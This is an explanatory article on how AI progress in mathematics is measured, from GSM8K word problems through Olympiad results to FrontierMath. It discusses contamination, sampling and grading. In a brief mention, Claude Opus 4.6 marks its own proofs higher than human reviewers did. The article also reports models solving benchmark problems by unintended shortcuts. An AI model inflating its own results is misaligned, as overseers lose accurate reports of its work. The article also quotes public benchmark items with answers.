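# Is AI's mathematical ability growing exponentially? How progress from school problems to research mathematics is measured

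## What is being claimed about AI and mathematics?

Language models are computer programs that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Early models were bad at mathematics. In 2021 OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, tested a model on arithmetic word problems. It got 55% of them right, while children aged nine to twelve got 60% on the same test. By the autumn of 2026, models from OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

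People in the AI industry usually describe AI's progress in mathematics as one continuous climb and call it exponential. A typical example is *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. He wrote that AI had struggled with elementary-school arithmetic three years earlier and was now starting to make progress on unsolved problems, and that "if the exponential continues" it would pass humans at nearly everything within a few years. People outside the AI labs have taken up the word too. *AI in mathematics 2026* (2026), an essay by a postdoctoral mathematician in Madrid, grew out of a talk titled "AI in math is going exponential".

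Accounts differ on how long AI took to get from grade-school arithmetic to research mathematics. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* puts it at two years, Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* at three, and Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* at five. Much of the difference comes from the choice of starting date. Mint's five years begin with the 2021 test, which, by Mint's account, an OpenAI model handled easily in 2023. A two-year account given in 2026 starts after most of the trouble with arithmetic was over, which makes progress look faster than it was.

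### Four claims that travel together

The statement "AI went from sums to theorems in five years, it is speeding up, and everything else is next" combines four separate claims.

1. Level: what mathematics the best systems can do now.
2. Speed: how long they took to get there.
3. Acceleration: whether the pace is itself rising.
4. Generality: whether ability in mathematics stands for AI ability in general.

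A single example can tell us a lot about the level of AI's mathematical ability. If a model has proved a hard theorem once, then models can prove some hard theorems, however many earlier attempts failed. This is why a result like the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified in November 2026, is such important evidence here.

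An AI's mathematical level is still hard to define, because people and machines often work together. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ernest Ryu, then a mathematician at UCLA, used ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old question about an optimisation method. The model "kept giving me incorrect proofs", Ryu said; he checked each one, kept the correct parts and fed them back. It is debatable whether the result shows the model's level or the pair's. Solving a problem someone else has posed is also different from doing research. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland made this distinction in Axios' *AI is changing math*, and he thought that some of Claude's recent work counted as research.

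A claim about speed needs at least two dated measurements on comparable material. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI's October 2026 release came from posing about 4,000 open problems to a model. (An open problem is one that nobody knows how to solve when the attempt begins.) OpenAI claimed results on 372 of them, with full solutions to 63% of those. Counting partial results, that is a success rate of about 9%, compared with 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The obvious explanation is that the two sets of problems differed in difficulty, since nobody believes that the technology lost four-fifths of its power. The October papers are therefore strong evidence of what AI can do, to the extent that they hold up, but almost no evidence of how fast it is improving. Most announcements don't even state how many problems were attempted. The mathematician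 Terence Tao, speaking to Quanta Magazine, described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

Showing acceleration requires at least three comparable measurements, two to establish a pace and another to show that the pace has changed. Many people claim acceleration without them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, wrote that AI was "dramatically ramping up in capability every month", and Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems* calls mathematics proof of "rapidly accelerating progress". They may be right, but steady progress would also produce a burst of famous results if famous problems are close together in difficulty. Suppose that a system's ability starts at zero and rises by one point a month, and that most open problems lie between 60 and 70 points. The system would solve none of these problems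 for sixty months and then all of them over the next ten, even though its rate of improvement never changed. Amodei says that AI now writes much of the code at Anthropic and so speeds up the development of its successors, which is a reason to expect acceleration but not a measurement of it.

The claim that AI's abilities are general has the largest consequences and the least direct support from mathematical results. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports an argument by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that because a model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a lack of intelligence no longer keeps AI from surpassing people in every field. Even if the proof is good, this conclusion needs evidence from the other fields.

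### What "exponential" means

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The formula for this is N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T), where N₀ is the starting amount and T is the doubling time. Linear growth and S-shaped curves are easy to confuse with exponential growth. Linear growth adds the same amount each year, and that amount can be large. An S-shaped curve starts out much like an exponential, then flattens as it nears a ceiling. Here are invented figures for all three.

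| Year | Exponential (doubles each year) | Linear (gains 20 each year) | S-shaped (ceiling of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 21 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 41 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 61 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 14 |
| 6 | 64 | 121 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 161 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 201 | 91 |

The linear quantity grows from 1 to 81 in four years and stays ahead of the exponential one until year eight, so fast growth does not show that a quantity is growing exponentially. The exponential and S-shaped columns are almost the same in the early rows. Someone with only three or four noisy data points could not tell them apart, though by year ten the exponential figure is eleven times the S-shaped one.

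An exponential trend speeds up in the sense that its yearly gains get bigger, but its doubling time stays fixed. Someone who says that an exponential trend is accelerating should mean that its doubling time is shrinking, which is a stronger claim and needs its own evidence.

Amodei's clearest example of an exponential is Anthropic's revenue. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that it grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. Revenue can grow tenfold repeatedly, though he conceded that this can't continue forever. Test scores have less room to grow. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for high-school students, OpenAI's best model scored 23% in mid-2023 and 95% at the end of 2024, according to Mint. The score roughly quadrupled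 in about eighteen months, but it can't do so again because the maximum is 100%. When Amodei describes the exponential of ability itself, he lists stages: a smart high-school student, a smart college student, and the beginnings of PhD and professional work. Ranking these stages doesn't by itself provide a quantity that could double.

### From a soda party to an open problem

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) published GSM8K, the source of the grade-school problems in claims about AI's progress. It contains about 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one sample printed in the paper, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Three people drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. She bought 36 and they drank 9 + 8 + 5 = 22, so 14 remain. The paper's solution gives 11 because it adds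 a stray 3 to the number drunk. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems contained serious errors, and this sample seems to be one of them.

Tina's party is a final-answer problem, so a program marks it by comparing the solver's number with the correct one. This takes little time or effort, but it has a known weakness: a solver can reach the right number by bad reasoning and still be marked correct.

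The International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best high-school students, is more demanding. The first problem of the first Olympiad, in 1959, was to show that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in lowest terms for every whole number n. The proof uses the fact that 3 × (14n + 3) − 2 × (21n + 4) = 1. Any number that divides both top and bottom must therefore divide 1, so the two have no common factor greater than 1. (Modern Olympiad problems are much harder.) The solution to a proof problem like this is a complete argument, which someone competent has to judge. Judging takes more work as the mathematics gets harder. Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, describes 30 mathematicians gathering at Harvard to grade AI systems' answers to just ten research-level problems.

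Olympiad problems have known solutions, and their setters know that a clever teenager can find one in a few hours. Research problems have no such guarantee, and a mathematician may spend years trying to prove something false. In 1946, for example, Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one centimetre apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. Four points can give five such pairs, if they form two equilateral triangles with a shared side. Erdős conjectured that, as n grows, the largest possible number of pairs rises only marginally faster than n. The conjecture stayed open until May 2026, when OpenAI published a counterexample, as The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports.

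A computer also cannot settle most such questions by checking cases. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) gives the standard example of the Riemann hypothesis. Before there was any proof, computers had confirmed it in trillions of cases, but a single exception among the infinitely many left unchecked would have disproved it.

A computer can check a mathematical argument. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a machine can verify every step. Proofs in Lean usually build on Mathlib, its main shared library of definitions and theorems. Translating ordinary mathematics into such a language is called formalisation. Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son's generation thrive?* compares the check to a spell-checker, which can confirm every word of an essay without confirming that it is the essay you meant to write. The weak point is the translation of the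 original problem into a formal statement. Of the results in OpenAI's October release, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but Leech and colleagues noted a few days later that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

### How a test score comes about

A benchmark, such as GSM8K, is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. That maximum may be slightly below 100% because answer keys can contain errors. In a problem about sodas at Tina's party, for example, a model that correctly answers 14 loses a mark.

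Contamination is a worse problem, because it inflates scores invisibly. Models train on much of the public internet, and if that training data includes the test problems or their solutions, a high score may reflect memory. Cobbe and colleagues set aside about 1,000 problems for testing but then put the whole collection online, so it could end up in any later model's training data. A stronger safeguard is a held-out set of problems that testers keep from the developers whose models they test. First Proof, the project behind the Harvard grading session, chose questions that were unlikely to have appeared in training data.

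A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem in a single try (pass@1), its chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and in a hundred tries it is above 99.9%, with no change to the model. Outside a test, somebody still has to pick out the correct attempt. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues had a model write 100 solutions to each problem and trained a second model, a verifier, to choose among them. This improved the score about as much as making the model thirty times larger.

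Generating those hundred solutions takes inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer questions rather than to train. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, are instead trained to use it on a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Writing out steps had already helped in the 2021 experiments, where one model's score fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when it had to answer immediately. A rise in scores between two dates can therefore come from a better model, more computation per question, or both, and readers can rarely tell which from the headline figure.

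### Why mathematics became the yardstick

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, tells The Decoder that mathematics is a practical way to test AI because the problems are clearly stated, the answers can be checked, and nobody argues over whether a result is right. This last point is less true of a 166-page proof than of a simple calculation. He also thinks mathematics tests the ability to reason at length without a mistake, which matters in other fields too, because a single mistake ruins a long argument.

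A modest improvement in how reliably a model completes each step could look like a large one on long problems. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and never catches its own errors, it completes an eight-step problem 66% of the time and a hundred-step problem 0.6% of the time. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes the hundred-step problem 37% of the time. Real models do catch some of their errors, so this calculation is simplified.

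Mathematics also lets us compare AI with people at many levels of ability, because schoolchildren, college applicants, contest winners and professionals all have scores or reputations to measure against. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's research chief, was one of nine entrants out of 8,586 to get a perfect score on the AIME when he took it as a high-school senior, so even people who have never seen the exam can tell how rare a perfect score is. But AI may not master skills in the order that humans do. According to Mint, OpenAI's best model in 2023 scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college-entrance test, at a time when AI tools were notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", a task people can do long before they can score that well on the SAT.

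Mathematics is easy to train AI on for the same reasons that it is easy to mark. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a program marks the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. This is repeated millions of times, so the marking has to be automatic, as it can be for mathematics and computer code. In his interview with Patel, Amodei named both as sources of objective rewards. He said his remaining doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, though he already saw substantial carry-over to such tasks. If he is right that these are the uncertain cases, mathematics is close to the best case for current training methods and therefore unrepresentative of AI as a whole.

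However, Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that many of the advances came from general-purpose models with no special mathematical training, although the models mostly reused techniques from the existing literature. This is evidence against the picture of AI as a narrow theorem-proving machine. It is weaker evidence that gains in mathematics carry over to other work, because a general-purpose model may still have been trained on a great deal of mathematics. Amodei described AI companies training their models first on contest problems, including the AIME, and then on broader tasks.

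## How did AI move from school arithmetic to Olympiad gold?

Four tests cover most of AI's progress in school mathematics. The first three have final-answer problems. The fourth, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), has proof problems, and human graders give each solution up to seven points.

| Test | Content | Size | Marking | Early score | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (2021) | Grade-school word problems | About 8,500, of which 1,000 for testing | Final answer | 55% (2021) | Between 2023 and 2025 |
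| MATH (2021) | US high-school contest problems | 12,500, of which 5,000 for testing | Final answer | 3–7% (2021) | By 2025 |
| AIME (yearly) | Harder US high-school contest | 30 a year | Final answer | 23% (mid-2023) | By May 2026 |
| IMO (yearly) | World high-school contest | 6 a year | Graded proofs, 42 points in all | 28 points (2024) | Companies claimed 42 points in July 2026 |

The last column is rough, because saturation is a matter of judgment and nobody records the day it happens.

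### Two forecasts from 2021

In the paper that introduced GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the sample problems and found that those with more parameters, the adjustable values set during training, scored higher. Extending this trend, they estimated that a score of 80% would take a model with 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as their largest model had.

Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported scores above 80% from small models. The model that solved the problems had 1.3 billion parameters, millions of times fewer than the forecast. The researchers had an OpenAI model write practice problems in the style of GSM8K, each with a solution in computer code. Training on these raised the small model's score from 44.6% to 68.2%, and using a second model to pick the best of several answers raised it above 80%.

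Cobbe and colleagues had called their extrapolation naive, and it failed because it assumed that training methods would stay the same. The small model's success also makes GSM8K look worse as a measure. A model trained heavily on one kind of problem can match a much larger general model on that kind, but its score is then little evidence of how well it does other mathematics.

MATH was much harder for the models of 2021. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) collected problems from decades of American contests and sorted them into five levels of difficulty. In one example, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to count the different pairs he can choose. He can choose two yellows or any of six pairs of different colours, so the answer is 7. The models tested in the paper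 answered between 3.0% and 6.9% of the problems correctly.

People found MATH hard too. Six university students each had an hour to solve 20 problems without a calculator. Their scores ranged from 8, by a student who disliked mathematics, to 18, by a three-time IMO gold medallist who lost two marks to arithmetic slips. A model that scores 95% on MATH therefore does better than a very strong person working by hand for an hour, though an expert with unlimited time could in principle get everything right.

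Hendrycks and colleagues were even more pessimistic, forecasting that on the existing trend a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach just 40% on MATH. They concluded that progress would require new algorithms, and that conclusion has held up better than the parameter estimate. Their models did worse when they wrote out steps before answering, the reverse of what Cobbe and colleagues saw on easier problems. Reasoning models arrived three years later, and *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) described both GSM8K and MATH as largely saturated.

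### Old exams and new ones

The rise in AIME scores to 95% by the end of 2024, reported by Mint, looks like the clearest case of rapid progress, but the models may have seen the questions in training. The AIME takes place every February, so any score from the end of 2024 must come from an exam that had been public for at least ten months.

Balunovic and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, measured how much this matters by comparing models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 papers. To adjust for any difference in difficulty, they used human results, treating the score that earned a student a given rank in 2024 as equivalent to the score that earned the same rank in 2025. Many models did better on the 2024 paper than this comparison predicts, often by 10–20%, and QwQ-Preview-32B did better by about 40%. The discrepancy was much smaller on the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which is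 less famous and so less likely to be in training data.

An error of 10–20% is large compared with the differences people use these tests to detect. On the 2025 AIME, the twelve leading models in the same study all scored between 83% and 95%.

The MathArena project tests models on new competitions, usually within hours or days of the event. Each model answers every question four times and its score is the average, so a lucky attempt counts for only a quarter of a problem. A model released before the contest can't have trained on its problems. MathArena also tests models released later, but marks their results with a warning.

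This greatly reduces contamination but doesn't eliminate it. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the 2025 AIME problems and found that 8 of the 30 had already appeared in a similar form. These were mostly the easier ones, and the researchers judged that the overlap did not affect the overall results. The warning label also applies to some of the most-quoted scores, such as GPT-5's 95% on the 2025 AIME, because OpenAI released the model six months after the exam.

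MathArena's results on the 2025 HMMT measure the speed of progress better than the AIME headlines do, because they compare all the models on the same problems. Models released before September 2024 scored below 10%. Scores rose sharply with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and by the summer of 2025 the best models scored around 90%. Some of the later models may have been trained on these problems, but the small difference between the 2024 and 2025 HMMT scores suggests that memorization explains little of the rise.

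In 2025 Balunovic and colleagues correctly warned that contests of this type might be saturated as early as 2026. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a follow-up from the MathArena team, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the 2026 AIME and called the contest useless for telling the best models apart. A table of MathArena results from September 2026, which *TCSAlgBench* (2026) reprints, gives the same model 100%, but a three-point difference means very little so close to the maximum score.

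### Right answers and complete proofs

MathArena also asked models to write proofs for the six problems of the 2025 IMO. Two human judges marked each proof without knowing which model had written it. GPT-5 came first with 16 points out of 42 (38%), below the 19 needed for a bronze medal, although it had averaged 91% on four contests that marked only final answers.

That gap overstates the difference between answering and proving, because IMO problems are also harder than AIME problems. Comparing models on the same exam papers is more informative.

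| Model | Average on four final-answer contests | IMO 2025 proofs (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.3% | 16.0 |
| Grok 4 | 90.4% | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 13.3 |

GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 were nearly tied on final answers, but GPT-5 earned three times as many points for proofs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed Grok 4 by eleven points on answers but scored much higher on proofs. Many of Grok 4's first responses gave only an answer, which would earn full marks on the AIME if correct but almost nothing at the Olympiad. Gemini tended to cite theorems that don't exist.

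Even these scores benefited from selection, because the model wrote 32 attempts at each proof and then judged them against each other in a knockout tournament. One of the human judges looked through a sample of the raw attempts and guessed that scores would have fallen below 10% without the tournament.

The weakness in proofs did not last. The best model available before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof contest that helps select the American IMO team, scored just under 5% on it. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 contest. The problems were different, but the format and intended difficulty were the same, and no plausible change in difficulty could explain a 93-point jump.

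By then the MathArena team was using AI models to mark the proofs, and people reviewed every solution afterwards. The scores depended on which model did the marking. Human reviewers gave the proofs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 47%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had given them 66%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had given its own work 59%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the same score as the humans. If nobody has checked an AI marker against human graders, its proof scores could easily be ten or twenty points too high.

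### The Olympiads of 2024, 2025 and 2026

AI's headline results at the IMO are silver, gold and a perfect score, but the conditions and the graders also changed every year.

In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 used formal methods, so people first had to translate the Olympiad problems into a formal language. Together the systems solved four of the six problems and finished one point below the gold-medal cutoff. The work took two to three days, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

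Google's 2025 entry, a version of Gemini Deep Think, had neither of these advantages. It read the problems as the organisers wrote them and produced ordinary written proofs within the time limit. It solved five problems for 35 points, the cutoff for gold that year. The programmer Simon Willison thought this much more impressive than the previous year's result, partly because a single model had done everything.

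IMO graders marked Google's proofs. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score in a statement that Google released and Dawn (2025) quoted. OpenAI also announced 35 points for an experimental model, but this was the company's own claim. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called his company's result the first official gold-level grade for an AI system.

Not everyone at the contest accepted the word "official". *IMO 2025* (2025), a first-person account published that week, argued that consulting a few graders is very different from submitting work through channels that all the officials endorse. Dolinar's statement answers most of this objection for Google's score, but it does not answer the account's other complaint, that no arbiter outside the companies had set and published the test conditions.

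Results from the public models of the same summer show how much scores depend on the procedure used. In MathArena's test on the same six problems, the best of these models scored 16 points, too few for bronze. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Huang and Yang that reached gold level with public models of that period by having them repeatedly check and revise their proofs.

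In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and the social-media firm Xiaohongshu, each claimed a perfect score of 42 points at the IMO. Only seven of the 666 students did as well. Xiaohongshu said that it received the problems after the students had finished, had a fixed time to respond and submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. It also said that it allowed no human help, including with choosing between solutions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026). Neither company published how much computing it used or how many attempts its system made.

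Other perfect scores came later, from less formal tests. Deedy Das, an American investor, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI and reported that all four scored 42 points. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) pointed out that AI agents based on Claude had marked those proofs.

| Year | Entry | Points | Who marked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Google's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | IMO graders; the IMO's president confirmed the score |
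| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | No official grading; OpenAI's own claim |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 16 | Two human judges for MathArena |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 each | IMO graders, by company and press accounts |
| 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | IMO graders, by the team's account |
| 2026 | Four models in Das's test | 42 each | AI agents based on Claude |
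| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Complete | Another AI model; three past IMO medallists reviewed its audits |

Huawei and Xiaohongshu gave their scores to the press themselves, and no named IMO official vouched for them, as Dolinar had for Google's. Moshkov and colleagues, who built NVIDIA's entry, describe official grading in 2026 in much more detail. Their system got full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6, for a total of 30 against a gold cutoff of 29.

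Their report also describes how much computation the system used within a student's time limit. For each problem, three versions of NVIDIA's model together wrote 384 attempts. AI verifiers then scored and criticised every attempt, and the models wrote up to 192 revisions a round in response. A proof passed only if all sixteen verdicts on it were favourable. The system submitted six proofs, each found within 100 minutes of the start of its session. They took 1,464 hours of processor time, so hundreds of chips were running at once.

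The system's own AI verifiers and a separate AI jury both gave slightly too many points, for a total of about 32. The whole excess came from Problems 3 and 6. Das's perfect scores were marked only by AI, so they could contain the same kind of error on the hardest problems.

*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) is better evidence that a complete solution was within reach. It tested five models on the 2026 problems, which postdate the models' training data. A solution earned seven points if it was complete and zero if any essential step was missing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed the contest under two different setups. The weaker models failed Problem 3 in all eighteen of their runs. For one of those models, GLM 5.2, a change of setup raised the total from 20.7 to 32.0 points, enough to move up a medal band.

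Together, these results make it very likely that the best systems could solve a whole Olympiad paper by the summer of 2026, even if any single announcement is doubted. It is harder to say how much better they were than the systems that won gold in 2025, because the gold cutoff fell from 35 points in 2025 to 29 in 2026. NVIDIA's 30 points earned gold in 2026 but would have missed it a year earlier.

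### Why saturated tests give no rate

GSM8K, MATH, AIME and the IMO are in roughly ascending order of difficulty, and AI systems passed them in roughly that order. We can tell from this that AI's mathematical ability improved, but we can't work out how fast without knowing how far apart the tests are in difficulty. Nobody has established how much more mathematical ability MATH requires than GSM8K, or whether the step from AIME to the IMO is larger or smaller than the step from GSM8K to MATH.

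The tests also overlap. Some of the hardest questions in MATH are old AIME problems, so a model that solves nearly all of MATH can already solve some AIME problems.

How hard problems are for people is an unreliable guide to the distances. Kangaroo, a multiple-choice contest for middle-school students, is much easier for people than the AIME. *Beyond Benchmarks* used a set of Kangaroo problems that rely on pictures, and Claude Opus 4.6 got only 72% of them right. The MathArena team suspects that models trained mainly on text put the picture into words even where a child would just look at it. The time people need to solve a problem, which is a few minutes for some and hours for others, is another possible measure of the distances.

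Even at a steady rate of progress, AI takes longer to saturate a test with a wide range of difficulty, so the faster saturation of recent tests does not by itself show that progress is accelerating. If a system's ability rises by 10 points a year, a test whose problems span 40 points of difficulty will take it four years, and a test whose problems span 10 points will take one year. Scores on MATH, which runs from easy questions for young teenagers to the AIME, took up to four years to go from 7% to saturation. Scores on the USA Olympiad, which has six problems, all hard, went from 5% to 98% in one year.

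Testers also choose new tests because models no longer fail the old ones. In August 2025 the MathArena team built a set called Apex by collecting contest problems and keeping only the twelve that no leading model had solved, so scores started close to zero. By May 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 80%. The rise reflects real progress, but selecting problems that models fail makes a graph of later scores look dramatic. The timing of the next such graph depends on when researchers write a harder test, such as the research-level FrontierMath.

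An average over many tests has a similar problem. The highest average score across MathArena's tests rose from 45% in May 2025 to 84% a year later, but the average depends on which tests are included, and MathArena regularly retires those that have become too easy.

Models that tie on a saturated test can still differ widely on a harder one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 100% on the 2026 AIME. On *TCSAlgBench*, a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, GPT-5.5 proved 18.1% of the results in five runs and Claude Opus 4.8 proved 4.5%.

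## What does FrontierMath measure, and what do its scores show?

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred difficult, original problems written by professional mathematicians. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, launched it in November 2024 and has published only twelve of the problems, to keep the rest out of models' training data. Fields medalist Timothy Gowers said that the ones he had looked at "appear to be at a different level of difficulty from IMO problems". Terence Tao thought that, in the near term, solving them without a real specialist would take something like a graduate student in a related field, perhaps working with AI and algebra software.

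The problems come in four tiers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate level to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A specialist typically needs several hours for one problem and several days for the hardest. The original collection had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4, but official scores leave out the public samples and so cover 290 and 48.

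Like GSM8K and the AIME, FrontierMath consists of final-answer problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model submits a short piece of Python code that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula. The model gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise. It can run its own code while working, so the scores measure how well it does mathematics with the help of a computer. It can also use up to a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) on each problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the limit was a tenth of that until November 2025.

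### Right answers without proofs

In one of the public samples, the task is to find a certain polynomial of degree 19. To see what this involves, take the simpler polynomial p(x) = x³ − 3x and plot every point (x, y) where p(x) = p(y). The equation rearranges to (x − y)(x² + xy + y² − 3) = 0, so the plot has two pieces, a straight line and an ellipse. The degree-19 polynomial must give a plot with at least three pieces, not all of them straight. It must also have real coefficients, begin with x¹⁹, contain only odd powers of x and include the term −19x. The answer to submit is its value at x = 19. (Strictly, x and y range over the complex numbers.)

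A solver who knows the rescaled Chebyshev polynomials, which include the example x³ − 3x, can finish quickly. The first two are x and x² − 2, and each later one is x times the previous one, minus the one before that. The fifth, x⁵ − 5x³ + 5x, gives a line and two ellipses. The nineteenth gives a line and nine ellipses, and its last term is −19x, as the problem requires. At x = 19, the first four polynomials equal 19, 359, 6,802 and 128,879, and the nineteenth equals 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179.

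That number is correct, but the argument doesn't show that the polynomial it uses is the only one that fits the conditions. Proving this takes much deeper mathematics, including an early twentieth-century theorem by William Burnside about groups of permutations. The marking program checks only the 25-digit number. The number is too long to guess blindly, but someone who spotted the pattern gets the same point as someone who proved everything.

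Models have taken shortcuts on the private problems too. Jay Pantone, who works in combinatorics, judged that models' solutions to two of his problems were valid but used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved another problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Finding obscure papers is useful in research, but the author meant to test a different skill.

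A model can also get a wrong answer by skipping the proof. The person who wrote one Tier 4 problem thought that models got it wrong because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. When he had to prove it in his own research, he found that the truth was more subtle.

Some successes are hard to attribute to shortcuts. GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, and then a harder version that he suggested afterwards. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, a higher FrontierMath score represents a better ability to solve short-answer problems that need deep background knowledge and precise calculation. The degree-19 problem fits that description, since solving it depends mostly on knowing about Chebyshev polynomials.

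### The scores since 2024

When FrontierMath launched in 2024, the best models solved under 2% of its problems. Tier 4 followed in July 2025. On the day it was announced, OpenAI's o4-mini led with 6.25%, or 3 of 48 problems, according to *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a page on the prediction market Manifold. GPT-5 Pro set a new record that autumn by solving six, one more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, this lead was not statistically significant. Epoch ran GPT-5 Pro twice, and it solved six problems each time, but not exactly the same six.

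By April 2026 progress seemed to have slowed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52% on Tiers 1 to 3, only two points more than GPT-5.4 Pro. It also gained about two points on Tier 4, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a web page that takes most of its scores from Epoch AI's public data file. In May Google's AI co-mathematician, a system that coordinates AI agents on research problems, scored 48% on Tier 4. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model scored 19% by itself, according to AgentWiki's *FrontierMath*, a second-hand source that cites newsletters.

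Scores then jumped: Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on Tier 4, and in September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% for the model of that name. However, Epoch AI had corrected a large part of the benchmark between the earlier scores and these. In the table, v1 refers to the original problems and v2 to the corrected ones.

| Date | System | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Problem set | Evaluator |
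|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | Best models at launch | Under 2% | – | Early v1 | Epoch AI |
| Jul 2025 | o4-mini | – | 6% | v1 | Epoch AI, via Manifold |
| Oct 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 29% | 10% | v1 | Epoch AI, commissioned by Google |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% | v1 | Epoch AI |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | v1 | Epoch AI |
| Jan 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 31% | v1 | Epoch AI |
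| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | v1 | Epoch AI |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 52% | 40% | v1 | Not stated; figures from OpenAI and LLM Reference |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | – | 48% | v1 | Not stated; figure from AgentWiki |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | v2 | Epoch AI |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.6% | v2 | Epoch AI, via LLM Reference |
| Sep 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 95% | v2 | Epoch AI, via LLM Reference |
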